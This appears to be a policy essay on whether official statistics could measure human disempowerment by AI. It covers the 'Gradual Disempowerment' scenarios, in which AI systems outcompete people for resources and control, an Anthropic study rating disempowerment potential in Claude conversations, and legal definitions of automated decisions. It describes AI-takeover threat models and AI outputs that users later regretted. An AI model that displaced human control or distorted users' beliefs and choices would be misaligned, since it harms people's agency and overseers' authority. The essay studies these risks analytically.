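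Causes are even harder to establish. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they think machines will soon take over. People's economic position could then weaken in sectors where official figures show little AI use, and a simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss the effect. People's position could also weaken for other reasons, such as the decline of a trade union. An agency can publish figures on AI use alongside figures on who makes decisions, but researchers would have to work out whether one explains the other.

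Whether a loss of influence is bad is a judgement that no survey could prove right or wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would regard even relative disempowerment, their milder scenario, as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing, even if living standards never fell. Somebody who cares only about living standards would disagree.

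In their more extreme scenario, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a seemingly wealthy economy. Almost everyone would call that bad, but agencies would detect it without a new indicator because they already measure poverty and prices. An indicator of influence would add more in the less extreme scenario, where people disagree more about whether the outcome is bad.

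The claim about catastrophe concerns the future. Besides H, Sienicki and Sienicki define a conditional probability, Q = P(not E | F), where F is a specified hazardous process involving AI and E is a permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Q is the chance that people keep or regain their influence if that process occurs. A country that had temporarily handed many decisions to software, but still had working courts and elections, might have a low H and a high Q. Surveys might one day yield a rough estimate of H, but they can't yield Q, which depends on whether people remain able to regain lost influence. Agencies publish projections, of population for instance, but those rest on long records of births and deaths, and nobody has a comparable record of societies losing control to machines.

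### Human influence and risk

Replacing "disempowerment" with "human influence" removes most of the judgement. If human influence means people's capacity to shape the outcomes of economic, political and cultural systems, it can rise or fall, and it may be good or bad, since bribery is also a form of influence. The term does not imply what caused a change or where it will lead.

An index of human influence still requires a choice about whose influence counts. A ruler who governed through obedient AI systems would have enormous human influence, so an index that only compared people with machines could show high human influence while almost everyone was powerless. Kulveit and colleagues treat power concentrated in a few human hands and power handed to AI systems as separate possibilities, and an indicator would have to do the same.

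Influence is also hard to observe because people may have it without using it. Suppose a bank keeps a village branch open. It may fear a protest from its customers, or the branch may simply make money. To tell these apart, one would need to know what the bank would have done if the customers had not cared. Disempowerment often leaves clearer traces in individual cases, such as a rejected applicant with nobody to appeal to. Measuring a loss of influence can't be easier than measuring influence, since it requires measuring influence twice. But researchers can collect cases that look like losses without measuring the level of influence in a whole society, which an official indicator of human influence would have to do.

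Calling something a "risk" describes a state of affairs and suggests that it could lead to a particular harm. Eurostat counts people as at risk of poverty if their disposable income is below 60% of the national median, a rule that staff can apply without forecasting anyone's future. An agency could likewise count firms as "at risk of disempowerment" if their use of automated decisions exceeded some threshold. But there is plenty of evidence that low income leads to hardship, and much less that automated decisions lead to a general loss of control, so the label would suggest a link that nobody has established.

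### Counting disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment under that name. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

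Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment, which concerns one person in one situation. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's authentic values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. For actions, they rated it severe when a user handed over many decisions across different areas of life. They compare this potential to the power a doctor's position gives over a patient's choices, which exists whether or not any harm follows.

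An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, then another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Of the three types, distorted beliefs had the most severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

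Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer. They appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, for example when users sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since people who regret something may never tell the AI.

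The ratings are less reliable than the decimals suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and the headline rates depend on the boundary between them. The classifier also flagged some conversations in which users ordered the AI to call *them* master, the reverse of what it was meant to detect. The data come from a single provider, and each conversation is assessed in isolation, so nobody can see whether a user later acted on the advice.

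The study also ran into difficulties with baselines and causes. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. It coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the software. Another possibility is that users had fewer ordinary complaints as the models made fewer simple mistakes, so personal conversations may have become a larger share of the feedback.

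Sharma and colleagues handle the question of harm more carefully than the name "disempowerment" suggests. They judge harm by each user's own values, which reduces the risk of imposing someone else's, and they accept that people may defer to others without being disempowered. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a conflict between what people like now and what is good for them later, or a lasting human wish to defer. The data don't show which explanation is right, so calling the pattern disempowerment goes beyond what the researchers counted.

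Much of "disempowerment" could have a plainer name. The severe level for actions could be described as "hands over many decisions to the AI" with little loss of meaning, as Hare would have predicted. McDowell's difficulty remains in the requirement that the decisions be "value-laden", because the rater has to see why a message to an estranged brother matters more than one to a plumber.

The study also measures something narrower than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy has been misled, but may have as much influence over the economy and the state as before. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflects human values, but they don't test this with the conversations they studied. To measure the effects on individuals,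 a statistical agency could ask a representative sample of people whether they had sent a message written by AI and later regretted it. The survey would cover every provider without needing access to anyone's conversations.

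## Whether agencies would see these indicators as advocacy

An agency would have little technical trouble asking the public about regretted AI messages. It might still hesitate, because the people keenest to have figures on human influence are those who expect people to lose it. The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. An agency must avoid even appearing to advance an agenda.
2. An indicator appears to advance an agenda if its name describes a harm and the people who request it predict that harm.
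3. An agency that notices this will decline the indicator.

If all three premises are true, agencies will decline an indicator of disempowerment. They might still accept the same figure under a plain name, or a request from people with no opinion on AI catastrophe, since the second premise covers neither case.

### Do the requesters' motives matter?

The National Academies warn agencies in their guide against even the appearance of manipulation, which comes close to stating the first premise, but the warning concerns the agency's own conduct. A group that wants to ban AI can ask for figures on it, as long as the group doesn't choose the sample or write the press release.

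A stricter rule would be unworkable. People rarely lobby for statistics on subjects they don't care about, so an agency that turned away everyone with a cause would miss much of what its users need. The guide tells agencies to consult organized groups. It also says that federal statistics can "delineate societal problems", and an agency usually measures a problem only after somebody has complained about it.

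However, a critic who learns that every request for an indicator came from one small network of researchers may still see advocacy, even though the agency chose the sample itself. The National Academies seem to share some of this concern, because they want agencies to check the affiliations and occupations of advisory committee members to keep the committees balanced.

The first premise is therefore true of an agency's conduct, but it does not rule out a subject because of who asked for it. An agency's choice of subject will still be harder to defend if the agency hears from only one kind of requester.

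### What people asked for in 2025 and 2026

Requests for data on AI and jobs are a fair test of the second premise, because many of the people who make them fear job losses and want governments to act.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), about 40 economists and policy experts urged the US Department of Labor to collect better data on AI and the labour market. They wrote that they disagreed about AI's likely effects and the role of government, and they ranged from Joseph Stiglitz, a prominent critic of free markets, to two scholars from the conservative American Enterprise Institute. They hoped to see workers "empowered by the rise of AI", a phrase as value-laden as "disempowerment", but they asked for ordinary data. They wanted a bigger sample and better response rates for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey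 behind the unemployment rate, and a supplement with questions on entry-level work and training.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organized the letter, describes itself in its press release *Economists to DOL* as dedicated to "policy advocacy in the public interest".

Congress has gone further than the economists. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), legislators attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget that called on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". In March 2026, nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter to the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau (Office of Senator Young, 2026).

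The senators also had policies in mind. *Kelly, Warner, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Letter Pushing for Better Federal Data*, from the Office of Senator Kelly, presents the letter as part of Kelly's plan to make AI work for everyone and "not just a few large companies". The Office of Senator Warner (2026) links the letter to a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs.

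In June 2026 a bipartisan group of senators, including Kelly, introduced a bill to widen data collection and require a yearly federal report on how AI affects the workforce, according to a New York Times article that the Greek news site ot.gr published in translation. Kelly argued in the article that a government would make mistakes if it made big decisions about AI without reliable data.

Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank, lists two other bills, one from Senator Jim Banks and one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would centralize AI measurement in an AI Workforce Research Hub, which is also a goal of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports Banks's bill, arguing that policymakers need to know which jobs are disappearing and what new work is replacing them.

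*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), by the same think tank's research director, contains the most detailed proposals, with eleven recommendations for American agencies. The European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute held a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked possible indicators for the EU. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) describes the results.

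| Request | Main figures wanted | Closest it comes to asking who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' letter, September 2025 (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Larger household survey; questions on entry-level work and training | The hope that AI will empower workers, with no question about it |
| Senators' letter, March 2026 (Office of Senator Kelly) | Occupations and wages of people who join or leave a firm; hires, job postings and layoffs due to AI | Whether a business attributes a layoff to AI |
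| Senate bill, June 2026 (ot.gr) | More data, and a yearly report on AI and the workforce | Nothing specific in the news account |
| Eleven recommendations, 2026 (Goldschlag) | Yearly AI questions for firms; AI questions for households; hiring data by occupation; usage data from AI companies | Whether AI automates a worker's tasks or helps with them |
| Brussels workshop, June 2026 (Goodger and Wierzbicka) | Junior vacancies; AI exposure and adoption by occupation; changes in firm structure due to AI; labour share of GDP | Changes in firm structure |

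The economists' letter, Goldschlag's recommendations and the workshop's four priorities contain no question about whether a person or a machine has the authority to decide. The closest topic is the automation of tasks, which the Census Bureau already asks about. In results that Goldschlag cites, 44% of firms using AI said it helped their workers do tasks, 10% had used it to replace tasks and 11% had created new ones. The 10% would include both a lender whose software refuses loans without review and a lender that had only automated the transcription of phone calls.

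The word "decision" does not seem to be the obstacle, because the Census Bureau already uses it to define AI for respondents. The longer definition in its Annual Business Survey, which Goldschlag reprints, also lists "decision management systems".

A likelier reason is that most of the requests come from people who study labour markets, and they have a more obvious use for data on hiring than for data on who approves a loan. In January 2025 the American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts, some from federal statistical agencies, to discuss what data would be needed to measure AI's effects on employment, wages, productivity, prices and profits. Vipin Arora, director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, wrote in June 2026 that many people's first concern was AI's impact on workers, the nature of work, productivity and the economy. This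 is one of three broad aspects of AI measurement that Arora (2026) says agencies are grappling with.

The Brussels workshop gave priority to the labour share of GDP, which is also the first economic metric that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The workshop wanted it as a measure of what AI does to workers' incomes, which is useful even to people who don't expect a loss of control.

### Does naming a harm make an indicator partisan?

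These requests show that the second premise is false as a general rule. "Job loss" and "displacement" describe harms, and many of the people who asked for the figures expect or fear those harms. One of the organizers calls itself an advocacy group, and several of the senators have related bills to promote. Yet the White House and legislators of both parties support the data collection. The premise would also imply that the unemployment rate looks partisan.

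A defender of the premise could reply that an onlooker would have more reason to suspect a campaign behind measures of human influence than behind job statistics. The congressional directive covers job creation as well as job loss and leaves open which will be larger. The economists' letter shows that people who expect AI to create jobs want the data as much as people who expect it to destroy them. Almost everyone also agrees on what losing a job is. "Disempowerment," however, covers only losses, and the researchers who want to measure it mostly share one theory about where the losses lead.

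This reply is fairly convincing for the name "disempowerment", but much less so for an indicator of human influence that could rise or fall. Someone who thinks Kulveit and colleagues are wrong should want such an indicator, because a stable reading would support that view, as the long stability of the labour share already does to some extent. Employers who say that their staff remain in charge could use it too. But these potential users would have to come forward before an agency could cite their interest.

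### How experts rate the loss of human agency

Concern about delegated decisions extends beyond the small group behind "Gradual Disempowerment". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

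One of the risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It adds that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". An agency could not use this definition as it stands, because a single figure combining delegated decisions, feelings of disempowerment and mental decline could rise for three unrelated reasons. Of the three, an outsider could observe only the delegation in a firm.

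Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in the subject, more than for most of the other risks. But it was not among the five risks they rated most severe over the next five years, or the five they most often chose as a top concern. Power centralization, in which a few people or organizations gain control through AI, was in both groups. The experts who rated power centralization put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18% on average if organizations and governments carried on as usual. An indicator of human influence would need to detect that kind of concentration as well, so the high rating gives some support to measuring influence, though not to measuring only the share that passes from people to machines.

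In individual comments, one expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years, which might also be the best time to prevent the worst outcomes. Another put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with practical countermeasures, and mentioned gradual disempowerment by name.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel members specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers do. The severity scale may also suit some risks better than others. Deaths and financial losses are easier to picture than slow social change, so the panel may have rated loss of agency too low.

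The study gives a statistical agency useful evidence that the subject matters to many specialists, but it does not show that a broad range of users want these statistics. The panel members study AI's harms, and only 12 of those who gave their type of organization worked for a government. Saeri and colleagues asked them about severity, vulnerability and responsibility, not about which statistics they needed. An agency would also want to hear from users with other reasons for caring about delegated decisions, such as bank regulators, consumer groups or employers.

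### Would an agency refuse?

The third premise is a conjecture about how officials would behave. Good evidence for it would be a written reply in which an agency turned down a question on human influence because the question looked partisan. The requests of 2025 and 2026 can't provide that evidence, because they concern employment, wages and productivity. An agency might also turn down a question on human influence for several other reasons.

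Money is the most obvious obstacle. According to the ot.gr translation, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told the New York Times that an extra $10 million a year would let the Bureau enlarge the sample of its monthly labour market survey. An agency that can't fund this improvement to one of its best-known products has little money for an untested indicator.

Respondents also have limited patience. The National Academies tell agencies to keep questions as unintrusive and easy as they can. Goldschlag reports that only about 10% to 15% of businesses reply to the survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks, and a longer form could lower that rate further. A manager may be willing to say that the firm uses AI but resent being asked whether its staff really control its decisions.

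An agency might also lack a mandate to measure human influence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can cite a congressional directive to justify tracking job loss, but that directive concerns AI's effects on the economy, so it would be a poor justification for measuring influence over courts or culture. Even with a mandate, progress can be slow. Potok (2024) observes that changes in methods and classifications often take several years to reach official statistics, and the senators evidently thought a reminder about the directive was necessary.

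The hardest problem may be deciding what to count. Goldschlag warns that each statistic needs the right unit of observation. Workers can describe their own tasks, but they are a poor source on why their employer laid people off. Human influence could be a property of a person, a firm, a single decision or a whole country, and each would need a different survey. Firms are a natural place to start, but the survey may go to a junior employee who doesn't know how the company makes decisions. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

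Researchers could separate these explanations from the fear of seeming partisan by proposing the same question to similar agencies under two titles, one about disempowerment and one about how organizations make decisions. If the agencies rejected both, the reason would probably be cost, burden or the lack of a clear unit. If they accepted the question only under the second title, that would be decent evidence for the third premise. The wording of the question would have to stay the same, because a plainer question may also be easier to answer.

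A supporter of the premise might say that such tests would miss cautious officials, who rarely refuse anything in writing and simply never put the subject on a list of proposals. This is plausible, given how strongly the codes warn against bad appearances, and it means that a lack of recorded refusals would be only weak evidence against the premise. But it wouldn't be evidence for the premise either, since there would also be no refusals if nobody had asked.

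Officials can also rename an indicator, or wait for researchers to try the question first, instead of accepting or declining it outright. Goldschlag points out that academic surveys sometimes show that a new federal question is worth asking. In 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions on generative AI to a survey they had modelled on the Current Population Survey, and Goldschlag now wants the official survey to build on what they learned. Researchers could test a question about who makes decisions in the same way. An agency considering it would then have evidence on whether people understood it, and the question might have a wider group of users.

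### The same charge against counting AI use

Agencies that count only AI use could be accused of the opposite bias, because a series on use can make more use look like progress. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note on the Federal Reserve's website, sort public indicators into capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption, then productivity and labour. This order comes from economic research on general-purpose technologies, in which better and cheaper technology leads to wide adoption, and adoption leads to measurable productivity gains. In this scheme, a firm without AI looks like a latecomer. Job losses fit under labour, but there is no obvious place for a firm that lets AI make decisions it should make itself.

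This side has commercial interests too. Goodger and Wierzbicka note that only AI providers can gather comprehensive data on how people use their products, and that these companies gain when everyone assumes that AI at work is inevitable. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on who ran the survey, who answered it and what the questions covered. A company that wants to show that AI is spreading rapidly through the economy can quote the 78% figure, which comes from a survey of senior executives that also counted robotics and autonomous vehicles.

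The charge of advocacy is weak when applied to the figure itself. "A quarter of firms use AI" contains no praise, and somebody who fears AI can read it as a warning. The Census Bureau also asks about AI's effects and publishes results that an agency trying to promote AI would be unlikely to publish. In its supplement, more than 95% of firms said that AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

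The charge of advocacy is stronger against a whole programme of statistics than against a single indicator. A critic who reads the American rule against selection widely enough to rule out an indicator of disempowerment would also have to question a programme that counts AI use but never measures who is in control. If the rule covers only how agencies publish their results, neither the indicator nor the programme would break it.

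Agencies can reasonably answer that users asked for figures on AI use and have not yet asked for figures on control. But this answer depends on who takes part in consultations, and people whose loan applications are rejected by a machine are unlikely to be consulted. So the charge gives agencies a reason to find out whether anyone needs a question on who decides. It does not justify the name "disempowerment", which would replace a hint of progress with a much stronger suggestion of decline.

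### Political pressure on the agencies

The argument about advocacy is probably stronger now than it was a few years ago, at least in the United States, because agencies have more to lose by seeming partisan. In early August 2025, President Trump dismissed McEntarfer from the Bureau of Labor Statistics after several disappointing jobs reports. HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* (2025) reported fears that this could further erode trust in the agency. Economists were already worried about the statistical system. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Economists' Letter in Support of US Statistical Agencies* (2025) reproduces an appeal they sent to the congressional funding committees on 29 July.

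By March 2026 the Bureau had an acting commissioner and the Census Bureau had an official "performing the duties" of its director, according to the address lines of the senators' letter. A temporary head who has seen a predecessor lose the job over ordinary employment figures has little reason to risk a dispute about AI and human control. The government can also end a series it dislikes, as the Department of Agriculture did with its annual report on food security.

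Losing public trust also has practical consequences. The National Academies attribute part of the decline in trust to public figures who disparage particular agencies or releases. If a controversial new indicator persuaded some respondents that an agency was partisan, they might stop answering its other surveys too. An experimental indicator could therefore make established statistics, such as the unemployment rate, less reliable.

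However, McEntarfer's dismissal is also a reason not to rely too much on a neutral name. Few official statistics have plainer concepts or broader support than the monthly jobs figures, yet she lost her post after disappointing figures. A government that promotes AI might be just as angry about a rise in "decisions made without human review" as about a rise in "disempowerment". A plain name would help mainly in the argument that followed. Critics could attack a disempowerment index by quoting its title, but an agency with a plainly named figure could point to the definition, its own mandate and the range of people who had asked for the figure.

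## Organizational use of automated decision systems as a neutral concept

"Organizational use of automated decision systems" is the obvious candidate for a plain name. An automated decision system is software whose output makes a decision or materially shapes one. This definition is too loose for a questionnaire because it could cover both a bank that uses a credit spreadsheet and a bank whose software rejects loan applications with no staff involved.

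### What an agency would count

An agency defining "organizational use of automated decision systems" has to decide what counts as an organization, a decision and a system, and what role the system must play in the decision.

The organization using an automated decision system is the firm or public body responsible for the decision. Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, so the business that runs the software may not be the one that refuses the loan. The simplest rule is to survey whichever organization tells the applicant the decision.

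The survey should name a kind of decision that affects a particular person or firm, such as granting a loan, inviting someone to a job interview or assigning a shift. Respondents can recognize these decisions more easily than the "major corporate decisions" that Kulveit and colleagues want to track.

The system is any software that produces an output about the individual case, whether or not it involves AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes this approach for federal departments. It covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, but excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. A statistical agency could adopt the same scope and exclusions, so that a manager would not need to know whether a supplier's product counts as AI.

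The system can have one of three roles. It advises if a person makes the decision after seeing its output. It decides subject to approval if it proposes an outcome that takes effect once a person accepts it. It decides alone if the outcome takes effect without anyone's approval. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) use a similar scale for software that manages workers. They found that most systems now in use assist human managers and do not replace them.

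The full definition would then be that an organization uses an automated decision system for a given kind of decision if, during the reference period, software produced an output about individual cases and that output informed a person's decision, took effect once a person approved it, or took effect without approval.

### Where three laws draw the line

A statistical agency can publish a separate figure for each role. Lawmakers have to set a threshold, because a legal duty either applies to a system or doesn't, and they have chosen very different ones.

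Suppose a bank's software scores every loan application and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer can overrule it, but in the past year she has accepted every recommendation. Does the bank make automated decisions?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a bank escape the rule by having an officer sign each decision. Article 22 therefore probably applies if the officer signs without opening the file,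 but probably not if she reads each file and happens to agree.

The answer may change if the score comes from outside the bank. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned OQ down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low.

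The CJEU wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not do so because it did not know how the score was calculated. The judgment did not settle whether the bank's own refusal was also "solely" automated. A statistical agency that applied this reasoning in a survey would have to record the decision at the credit agency, and might find few automated decisions at the banks that rely on its scores.

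Canada's threshold is much lower. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive doesn't apply to private banks, but if a federal department used the system for its own lending, the system would be in scope however carefully the officer worked. The Government of Canada also includes software that only summarizes a client's file for the officer who decides. The government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, accountability and testing, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*, but its guide still tests whether a system assists or replaces judgment.

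California's rules depend on the quality of the review. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or "substantially replace" it. Under the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Clearwater notes in *CCPA's New Era* that the rules apply to "significant decisions", which include lending. The officer who signs unread files has the authority but does no analysis, so the bank is covered. If she starts to read the files and understands the score, the bank is no longer covered, even if every outcome stays the same.

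| Threshold | Nobody reviews the output | Officer signs without reading | Officer reads every file and agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 (the bank's own decision) | Covered | Probably covered, though not on a literal reading | Probably not covered |
| Canada (if a federal department made the loan) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California | Covered | Covered | Not covered if she understands the score |
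| Role in the proposed statistic | Decides alone | Decides subject to approval | Decides subject to approval |

These differences could produce very different statistics, all of them accurate. In a hypothetical group of 100 lenders, 10 let software decide alone, 40 have officers who sign without reading, 30 have officers who review the files properly, and 20 use no software. Under the Canadian test, 80 of them would count as users of automated decision systems, compared with 50 under the Californian test and only 10 under a literal reading of "solely".

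The role categories avoid the choice between 10, 50 and 80, but they group the careless officer with the careful one, because whether someone approved an output is much easier to establish in a survey than how hard that person thought about it.

### Is the concept neutral?

All three legal definitions come from rules meant to protect people. The CJEU justified the strict requirements of Article 22 by citing the "particular risks" that automated processing poses to individuals' rights and freedoms. The Treasury Board of Canada wants automated decision systems to reduce risks to clients and society, although it also wants more efficient and consistent decisions. California's definition belongs to a consumer privacy law. An agency that adopted one of these definitions would adopt a concept designed with the risk of harm in mind.

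Each threshold also reflects a view about what people are owed. The EU rule makes most sense if the main danger is that no person is involved. Canada's makes more sense if software can sway an official who still signs the letter. California's drafters evidently thought that a person's presence matters only if she contributes to the decision. Statisticians can't settle this disagreement with better data, because the parties could agree on every fact about the bank and still differ about what people are owed.

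Politics affected the Californian threshold. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated human decisions, which is closer to the Canadian approach. Faegre Drinker reports that the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. The news site StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups had urged the agency not to overregulate AI, and that it removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the rules. One member of the public then worried that companies would escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were AI. The agency replied that the definition includes any technology that replaces human decision-making, including AI. Others complained that the definition was still too broad.

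Choosing which decisions to include also involves values. California's list covers lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but excludes advertising. The list reflects a defensible view of which decisions matter most in people's lives, but someone worried about political manipulation would draw up a different one.

Like almost all official statistics, including the unemployment rate, the concept is not free of values. A more useful standard is whether people who disagree about AI could accept the definition before they saw the results and use the figures afterwards. For example, a union official may be appalled that software refused a loan without human review, and the bank's chief executive may be proud of it. Although they could not agree that the bank had "lost control", they can agree that the software refused the loan without review.

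The distinction matters because people can attack a concept on one ground and defend it on the other. Lawmakers' values can shape a definition without making it favour one side, and a definition made entirely of descriptive words could still be unacceptable if one side had chosen it to get a high number.

Some evidence suggests that people with different views can use the same figures on automated decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed employers about software that manages workers. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, it reported that 60% of managers thought such tools had improved their own decisions, and that nearly two-thirds of those using them had at least one concern. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD called the adoption rates "alarming" in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need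 for worker protections* (2025). A business group could instead quote the 60% figure from the same survey.

The subject is still politically charged. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) records that Parliament voted in December 2025, by 451 to 45 with 153 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, had urged members to reject the report behind the resolution. Both sides could use good figures, but each would also have reason to prefer a definition that helped its case.

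A survey lowers the stakes somewhat because no legal duty depends on the answer, but respondents may still worry. A European bank may fear that ticking "software decides alone" admits to something Article 22 restricts, and tick "subject to approval" instead. The UN's principles require agencies to keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics, but this reassures the manager filling in the form only if they know about it and believe it. An agency should expect some underreporting of full automation, especially where the law is strict.

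### Similar questions in existing statistics

Official surveys already come close to this concept. Eurostat's annual survey of how enterprises use information technology includes an item on AI technologies "automating different workflows or assisting in decision making". National statistical offices across the EU put this item to businesses, so the idea that software assists decisions is not too controversial for a European questionnaire. But the item is a weak measure of who decides. It joins two activities with "or", so a firm that uses AI to file invoices gives the same answer as one that uses it to choose whom to hire. It also leaves out systems that don't use AI.

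Labour statisticians have gone further in measuring authority itself. In 2018 their international conference, convened by the International Labour Organization, adopted a new classification of status in employment, ICSE-18. One of its two main criteria is "type of authority", which covers how much control workers have over the organization of their work, what authority they have over the business they work for, and how far they depend on someone else for access to the market. The classification uses these criteria to separate independent workers from dependent ones.

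ICSE-18 also introduced a category called dependent contractors, who have a commercial contract instead of an employment contract but whose work is controlled in important ways by another business. A driver who finds passengers through an app may belong here if the company behind the app sets the fares. An interviewer can find this out by asking who sets the price, without mentioning power or exploitation. The category is limited as a measure of automation because it describes a worker's relationship with a business. If the company replaced its human dispatchers with software, the driver's category would stay the same.

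The OECD's employer survey is the closest match in subject, although it was research rather than a regular official statistic. More than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States answered questions about 15 uses of software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu), the OECD paper with the full results, defines algorithmic management as software that fully or partially automates tasks traditionally carried out by human managers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines it in similarly plain terms, as the use of computer-programmed procedures "to coordinate labour input in an organisation".

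The 15 uses fall into three groups: instructing workers (for example by allocating schedules), monitoring them and evaluating them. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had adopted at least one such tool. The share averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. Intensity of use differed even more. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while most Japanese firms with any tools had only one type.

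The OECD attributes the high overall rates to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it, so a firm that only records working time electronically would count. The rates for specific uses are more informative. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. These results suggest that managers can answer questions about particular decisions, but the wording "fully or partially" groups a tool that drafts a warning for a manager with one that issues the warning itself.

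In Canada, administrative records could supplement a survey. Federal departments must fill in a questionnaire for each automated decision system they plan to use and publish the results. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* advises departments to gather information beforehand on how the system will assist or replace a human decision-maker. An agency could count systems from these forms without burdening anyone further. But the forms are designed to assess risk, and departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A statistician would want to record "don't know" instead. The forms also cover only the federal government.

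### How much difference the wording makes

De Micheli and colleagues compared the OECD survey with three other European surveys from 2024 and found that they gave very different pictures.

| Survey | Who answers | Share with algorithmic management, EU | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | 42.3% | 38.1% | 70.1% |
| Special Eurobarometer | Workers | 51.3% | 47.5% | 47% |
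| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | Workplaces | 14.5% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| OECD employer survey | Managers at firms | 79% (four countries) | 78% | Not covered |

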